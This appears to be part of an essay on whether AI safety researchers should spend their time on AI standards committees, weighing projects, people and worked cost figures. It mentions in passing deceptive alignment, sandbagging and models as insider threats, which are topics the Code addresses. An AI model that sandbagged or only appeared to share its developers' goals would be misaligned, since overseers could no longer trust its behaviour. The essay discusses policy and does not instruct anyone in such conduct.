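Three of the nine projects were technical research or close to it. In one, Chan would have worked on ambitious interpretability, the attempt to understand most of what a neural network does, starting from its smallest components. Another was to turn other people's promising but half-finished work into proper papers. The third was to write research agendas and lists of concrete problems for neglected subjects such as deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals.

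Three more projects were about money. Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest funder, had one person evaluating its technical AI safety grants, and Chan thought it would be valuable to help it give more and to raise money from other donors. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to independent researchers, needed a new chair, and Chan guessed a well-run fund could distribute $10 million a year. The remaining projects were to recruit senior academics and engineers, improve mentoring for junior researchers, and write blog posts.

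For someone with Chan's range of skills, the alternative to standards work is often something other than research. The *v* in the formula should be the value of the best available alternative, and an hour spent choosing grants or training several new researchers may be worth more than an hour of research. Chan thought technical research was the most likely choice, but expected to spend at least two weeks deciding which research to do.

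Chan was nevertheless "reasonably sure" that the standards work was among the most useful things to do. The group's part in the safety frameworks that the Code now requires gives that view some support. The work also did not replace research altogether. By Chan's account, much of the job at ARC Evals was getting projects finished and written up, which is the second project on the list.

Chan wrote the list in about eight hours and warned that many of its facts might be wrong. The list also gives the main uncertainties about each project, including whether ambitious interpretability is possible at all. A fair comparison has to include such doubts about research as well as standards work, because a researcher who leaves a committee to get back 390 hours may spend them on an approach that fails.

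## Which researchers are best placed to do it

Whether five hours a week on a committee is time well spent depends on the researcher. One who notices that a draft clause rests on a mistake, and can write a better one, may justify the time with a single standard. An equally able researcher might spend 18 months learning the procedures and then leave for a new job.

### What the work requires

Researchers add most when a text depends on something they know and the other drafters don't. In the Code, safety researchers' influence is clearest in the passages on sandbagging and on models as insider threats. Sometimes a single fact is enough. *Techies Wanted*, an essay urging people with technical backgrounds to consider policy work, describes an influential policymaker who did not know that fine-tuning a model (training it further, which can strip out its safeguards) takes a small fraction of the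 computing power needed to train it originally. Learning this apparently led the policymaker to favour restrictions on open-sourcing some models. The story is second-hand. Most committee members also know more about AI than most legislators do, so the facts they lack will be more specialised.

Independence from the regulated companies matters most for questions of judgement, such as how much risk is acceptable or who may test a model, and much less for defining a confidence interval.

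Where a researcher lives can rule out some of the work. JTC 21 takes its experts from European national committees, so someone in Toronto would need a European affiliation or an organisation with liaison status. SC 42 is more accessible because it has members on every continent. Cihon reported in 2019 that the US mirror committee was open to any US national whom the work materially affected, at a cost of several hundred to several thousand dollars a year. The Code's chairs faced no such barrier. Kroet (2024) reports in *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code* that they came from the EU, the US and Canada.

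Members also need to stay on the committee. Roberts and Ziosi heard from interviewees that newcomers reopen nearly settled questions, and that some take part improperly because they don't understand the procedure. Other members can easily sideline someone who attends only occasionally. Standards bodies offer training courses, but the interviewees rarely mentioned them as useful, so people presumably learn by attending meetings. A postdoctoral researcher on an 18-month contract is therefore a poor candidate for a working group, however much they know about AI.

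Drafting standards and codes is a different skill from research. A clause has to work even when the reader wants to do as little as possible, whereas a paper can deal with an awkward exception in a footnote. Engineers who have written test procedures and lawyers who have drafted contracts have practised this kind of drafting.

Finally, the field loses less if the hours come from someone whose research others could do nearly as well.

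Hardly anyone meets all six requirements, but few tasks need them all. Commenting on a NIST draft takes relevant knowledge and the ability to write wording that NIST can use, while serving in a JTC 21 working group takes nearly all six.

### Six kinds of people

The ratings below are judgements about a typical person of each kind. The table leaves out residence because it varies within every group.

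| Kind of person | Knowledge of frontier risks | Independence from developers | Ability to stay for years | Drafting skill | Research given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eminent scientist who chairs | High | High | Low | Medium | High |
| Governance researcher with technical training | Medium | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Evaluation specialist | High, but narrow | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium to high |
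| Full-time standards specialist | Medium | Depends on employer | High | High | Low |
| Government institute staff | High | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| AI company employee | High | Low | High | High | Low for dedicated standards staff |

An eminent scientist such as Yoshua Bengio brings authority, which helps when companies must agree to sign a text and governments must accept it. But hiring managers in AI safety say that a shortage of senior people to supervise junior ones is holding back their organisations, and each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well. A year of chairing may therefore slow down several other people's research as well as the chair's own. This loss is justified if the scientist leads the drafting of something like the Code, especially with vice-chairs to share the writing, but not if they join a working group to argue about definitions.

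Governance researchers with technical training are better suited to sustained drafting. Anthony Barrett, who wrote recommendations for NIST in 2022, was still working on the Berkeley profile three years later. That profile, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), drew on NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk management. Governance researchers may lack recent experience of running experiments, but they can recruit a co-author who has it. One of Barrett's co-authors was Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher.

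Evaluation specialists know a great deal about a few provisions, so they should usually comment only on those. MLCommons, the engineering consortium, reports that two ISO/IEC standards cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. This is a modest success, since a company can follow a standard without using the tests it gives as examples, but it took little work because the benchmarks already existed. Evaluators also have conflicts of interest, because they may need a developer's goodwill to get access to its next model and they benefit if a standard recommends their own test.

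James Gealy of SaferAI is the best-documented full-time specialist. According to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), Gealy spent fifteen years as an electrical engineer in spacecraft testing and operations at Northrop Grumman and Airbus, and has experience of risk management and writing technical procedures. Gealy co-edits JTC 21's standard on AI risk management, edits SC 42's text on benchmarking and red teaming, and leads a preliminary SC 42 project on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. This is too much work for someone with only five hours a week. Someone who works on three related texts can also keep them consistent, though the field then depends heavily on one person's judgement.

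Government institute staff have expertise and can speak for a public body, but a new government can change their instructions, as it did at the US centre. Governments can also draw attention to a subject. Singapore announced a proposal for the benchmarking and red-teaming text, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on 20 April 2026, while hosting SC 42's plenary. Indiplomacy (2026) reports that more than 250 experts from over 35 countries attended. The project was already on SC 42's programme. MLCommons contributes to it and Gealy edits it, so the text combines a government's backing, an evaluation group's methods and a specialist's drafting, which none of them could easily have supplied alone.

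Employees of AI companies know things outsiders can only guess at, such as which tests fit into a release schedule and which precautions engineers quietly switch off. But their employers have to pay for whatever a standard requires. This conflict of interest matters for INCITS 594202x, a planned framework for managing the unique risks of frontier AI and the US standard closest to safety researchers' concerns. *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a call for participants from ANSI, which accredits US standards developers, quotes the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. The same person was due to moderate a discussion of the standard in July between experts from Microsoft, NIST and Barrett's centre at Berkeley.

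Excluding the companies would leave the committee ignorant of how developers work. It would be better for their employees to supply evidence about cost and feasibility while someone independent drafts the clauses on acceptable risk and outside testing. A company safety researcher may sincerely want strict rules, but other members cannot easily tell whether the researcher is free to argue for them.

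### Early-career researchers

Junior researchers usually have more years than senior ones to use what they learn from standards work, and the research they give up to do it tends to be less valuable. But they move between short contracts and need publications, and standards do not list their authors.

The AI Standards Lab, which drafts material for standards bodies, offers some evidence that public work on standards can lead to publications. Four of the six people who wrote its 2024 catalogue of AI risks also co-wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), as did Gealy and academics such as Stephen Casper. The four might have joined the project anyway, and being one of 29 co-authors won't secure anybody a permanent post, but their involvement does show that people who work on standards can remain part of the research community.

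The World Health Organization's experts also gained citations after working on its air quality guideline, but they were mostly chosen for research they had already done, so someone two years into a doctorate cannot count on the same benefit. A junior researcher should therefore start with work they can show an employer, such as a public comment or a catalogue entry, before committing to a confidential working group. The Lab has advertised for remote volunteers with flexible hours, which makes it easier to try the work before depending on it for a career.

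### Dedicated staff and ready-made text

A committee can use researchers' knowledge without taking much of their time. In the 2022 reply to O'Keefe and colleagues, Cihon recommended that AI laboratories employ people to follow the standards bodies, as large companies do. These staff would attend meetings, read drafts and notice when a provision needed specialist knowledge. They might then bring a researcher to one meeting, or circulate a draft submission inside the laboratory for comments. The researcher would spend a day or two on this, and the staff member would follow the committee for the rest of the year.

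The laboratory pays for all this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind now employ people who work on standards, so laboratories have at least partly adopted the idea, though neither company appears to have published a list of clauses it obtained. This model is convenient for the researcher but does nothing about the conflict of interest. Non-profits can use it too. SaferAI employs Gealy as a standards specialist alongside researchers who model AI risks.

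Cihon also suggested a recurring survey asking safety experts which practices are mature enough to standardise and which should come first. Answering it might take each researcher half an hour. Committees would learn which proposals had wide support among specialists, so they wouldn't have to rely on whichever specialist happened to attend.

The AI Standards Lab saves time by writing passages that a committee can copy. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) put the Lab's catalogue, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, in the public domain so that anyone can copy and alter its text without permission or credit. They also avoided copying text from other sources, because a standards body needs to be sure it has the right to sell what its members submit.

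Each entry has a title and a short description of a source of risk or a measure for managing it. According to one entry, developers can document how they collected, labelled and maintained a dataset, and how people might accidentally misuse it. The catalogue does not specify when they should do so, and a drafting group would add that, perhaps by changing "can" to "shall". Separating these tasks is sensible because experts can agree on what a measure is while disagreeing about whether to require it.

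Gipiškis and colleagues also label measures still at the research stage as "experimental". This helps drafters without technical training tell established practices from promising ideas, which is much of what a researcher would contribute to the drafting. Engineers can also use the list of risks as a checklist, though it is not exhaustive.

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $200,000 to the Lab for standards and risk management frameworks. At an assumed $60 an hour for salary and overheads, that would pay for about 3,300 hours, or nearly two working years. Eight or nine working group members would spend roughly the same time on an 18-month standard if each worked five hours a week.

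It is unknown how much of the Lab's work has been adopted. The catalogue came out in October 2024, in time for the Code's drafters to use it, but nobody appears to have traced a clause in the Code or a published standard to it. JTC 21's confidentiality rules hide any contributions the Lab made directly. Still, the catalogue's influence would be unusually easy to test, because its text is public and a computer could search each new standard for matching phrases. The checklist for AI risk management that Portail Qualité lists among JTC 21's projects would be a good place to start. Drafters may rewrite what they borrow, so a search would find only some of the Lab's influence.

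### What intermediaries might lose

Researchers have good reason to worry about sending a specialist in their place. Suppose a clause requires developers to test a model with its safety restrictions removed, and a company proposes changing "removed" to "reduced". A specialist who has never run such a test may accept the change as harmless, whereas an evaluator would know that even a weak restriction can hide a dangerous capability. The specialist may also find it harder to persuade the group, since an opponent can ask for experience that only the researcher has.

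The German interviews about ISO standards partly support this objection, since those standards seem to seldom cite papers unless an author takes part in the work. But the interviews do not show how many committees had an intermediary whose job was to look for research, and AI committees have only recently begun to get such intermediaries.

The loss of detail is easier to fix than the loss of authority. Committees work largely through written comments, so a specialist can often send a proposed change to a researcher before replying. Researchers could also write down which wording they would defend and why, so the specialist knows where to compromise. This works badly when a group must settle everything in one meeting, as JTC 21's tight limits on resolving comments may require.

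Procedure matters a lot in a standards committee, so a regular member who knows the rules may have more influence than a famous visitor. Reputation probably matters more than procedural knowledge for the Code, where thirteen appointed experts had to win the confidence of companies, governments and the public.

Joint research is another way to keep intermediaries well informed. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) systematically compares AI companies' safety frameworks with international risk management standards to find where they agree, where they differ and what each could borrow from the other. Its 23 authors include Gealy and the Lab's Koen Holtman, as well as AI governance researchers. A specialist who has worked through such a comparison will know which parts of a company's framework a standard already covers, and whom to contact about the rest.

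### Does AI safety train too many researchers?

Intermediaries may also be hard to find. Some people who study AI safety careers argue that the field trains too many researchers and too few people for other roles. By one count in 2025, it had more than 20 full-time fellowships, but only three were for people who did not want to do research, and none of those three accepted more than 2% of applicants. In 2026 the organisers of a new programme for generalists estimated that research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year and other fellowships about 300. The organisers had a reason to exaggerate the gap because they were promoting their programme, but it is too large for that to explain all of it.

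On this view, the fellowships require people to prove themselves at research before they can enter AI safety, even if they would be much better at running organisations or working with governments. Some later move into those jobs, where they use their second-best skill. Others never get in, or conclude that research is the only way to help.

People who hire for the field have replied that they can teach a technical person to manage, but can't easily teach a manager enough of the technical side to set priorities. One of them added that there are already many efforts to train people in government and policy. These are fair points about leadership jobs, but standards work calls for someone in between. An engineer from aviation or medical devices may suit it better than either a new machine learning graduate or a general manager. Such engineers already understand testing and formal procedures,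 so they mainly need to learn how AI models fail. Gealy's career fits this pattern.

If the argument about training is right, each additional researcher adds less, so less research would be lost by moving some existing researchers into standards work. The organisers of the new programme thought this was especially true outside the top tenth of research talent. They also thought that AI might automate safety research sooner than most other work. National committees will presumably still want human members, so a seat on one may keep its value for longer than some kinds of research.

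### An interpretability researcher in the United States

A researcher at an American university who studies what happens inside neural networks cannot join JTC 21 without a European affiliation, and its drafts for high-risk systems have little to do with this research. The most relevant text is the new US framework for frontier AI, and any interested researcher can ask INCITS about joining the work on it.

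The researcher should probably not take a seat yet. Interpretability has few settled methods that a standard could require, so the time is better spent developing them. The researcher could instead write to someone already involved, such as a member of the Berkeley group, and offer to review any clause that accepts an explanation of a model's internal workings as evidence that the model is safe. If such a clause is careless, a developer could satisfy it with a plausible but wrong explanation. The researcher could also spend an afternoon checking the AI Standards Lab's section on interpretability and sending corrections.

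If the US committee decides to make interpretability central to its framework, the researcher should instead consider joining while interpretability is under discussion, because the text would then depend on knowledge that few other members have.

### An evaluation researcher in Germany

A researcher at a German university who designs tests for dangerous capabilities has a much better case for joining a committee. Their research provides material for ISO/IEC 42119-8, and they can seek appointment to a working group through DIN, Germany's national standards body.

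DIN (2026) scheduled the German enquiry on JTC 21's draft risk management standard for 11 September to 11 November 2026, and other drafts will follow. ETUC notes that anyone in a country whose standards body belongs to CEN and CENELEC can comment at public enquiry without joining that body. The researcher could start by submitting one table of comments on the clauses about testing. If they enjoy the work and can commit to several years, they should apply to the mirror committee and ask their university to count the hours as work.

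Funding may be available. StandICT.eu has supported an expert at a Croatian company to work on the risk management draft, according to its *Bruno Banelli*. The European Commission has said that the programme's next call will focus on AI and harmonised standards. It has also said that the Commission's grants to the standards bodies can pay for experts to fill technical gaps. A researcher who expects to leave Germany within two years should only submit comments. If the AI Office reopens the Code, comments on the Code's testing provisions should come first, because the Code applies directly to the most capable models.

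The formula for comparing standards work with research gives very different results for an evaluation researcher and an interpretability researcher. Suppose, using invented values throughout, that both spend 390 hours in a working group whose text reaches a fifth of developers. The evaluation researcher has a 25% chance of changing a provision and produces by-products worth 100 research hours, while the interpretability researcher has a 5% chance and produces no by-products. To break even, the evaluation researcher would need a provision worth 5,800 research hours, or a little over three working years. The interpretability researcher would need one worth 39,000 hours, or about 22 years. If the interpretability researcher instead spent only eight hours on a review, with a 2% chance of changing a provision, the break-even value would fall to 2,000 hours.
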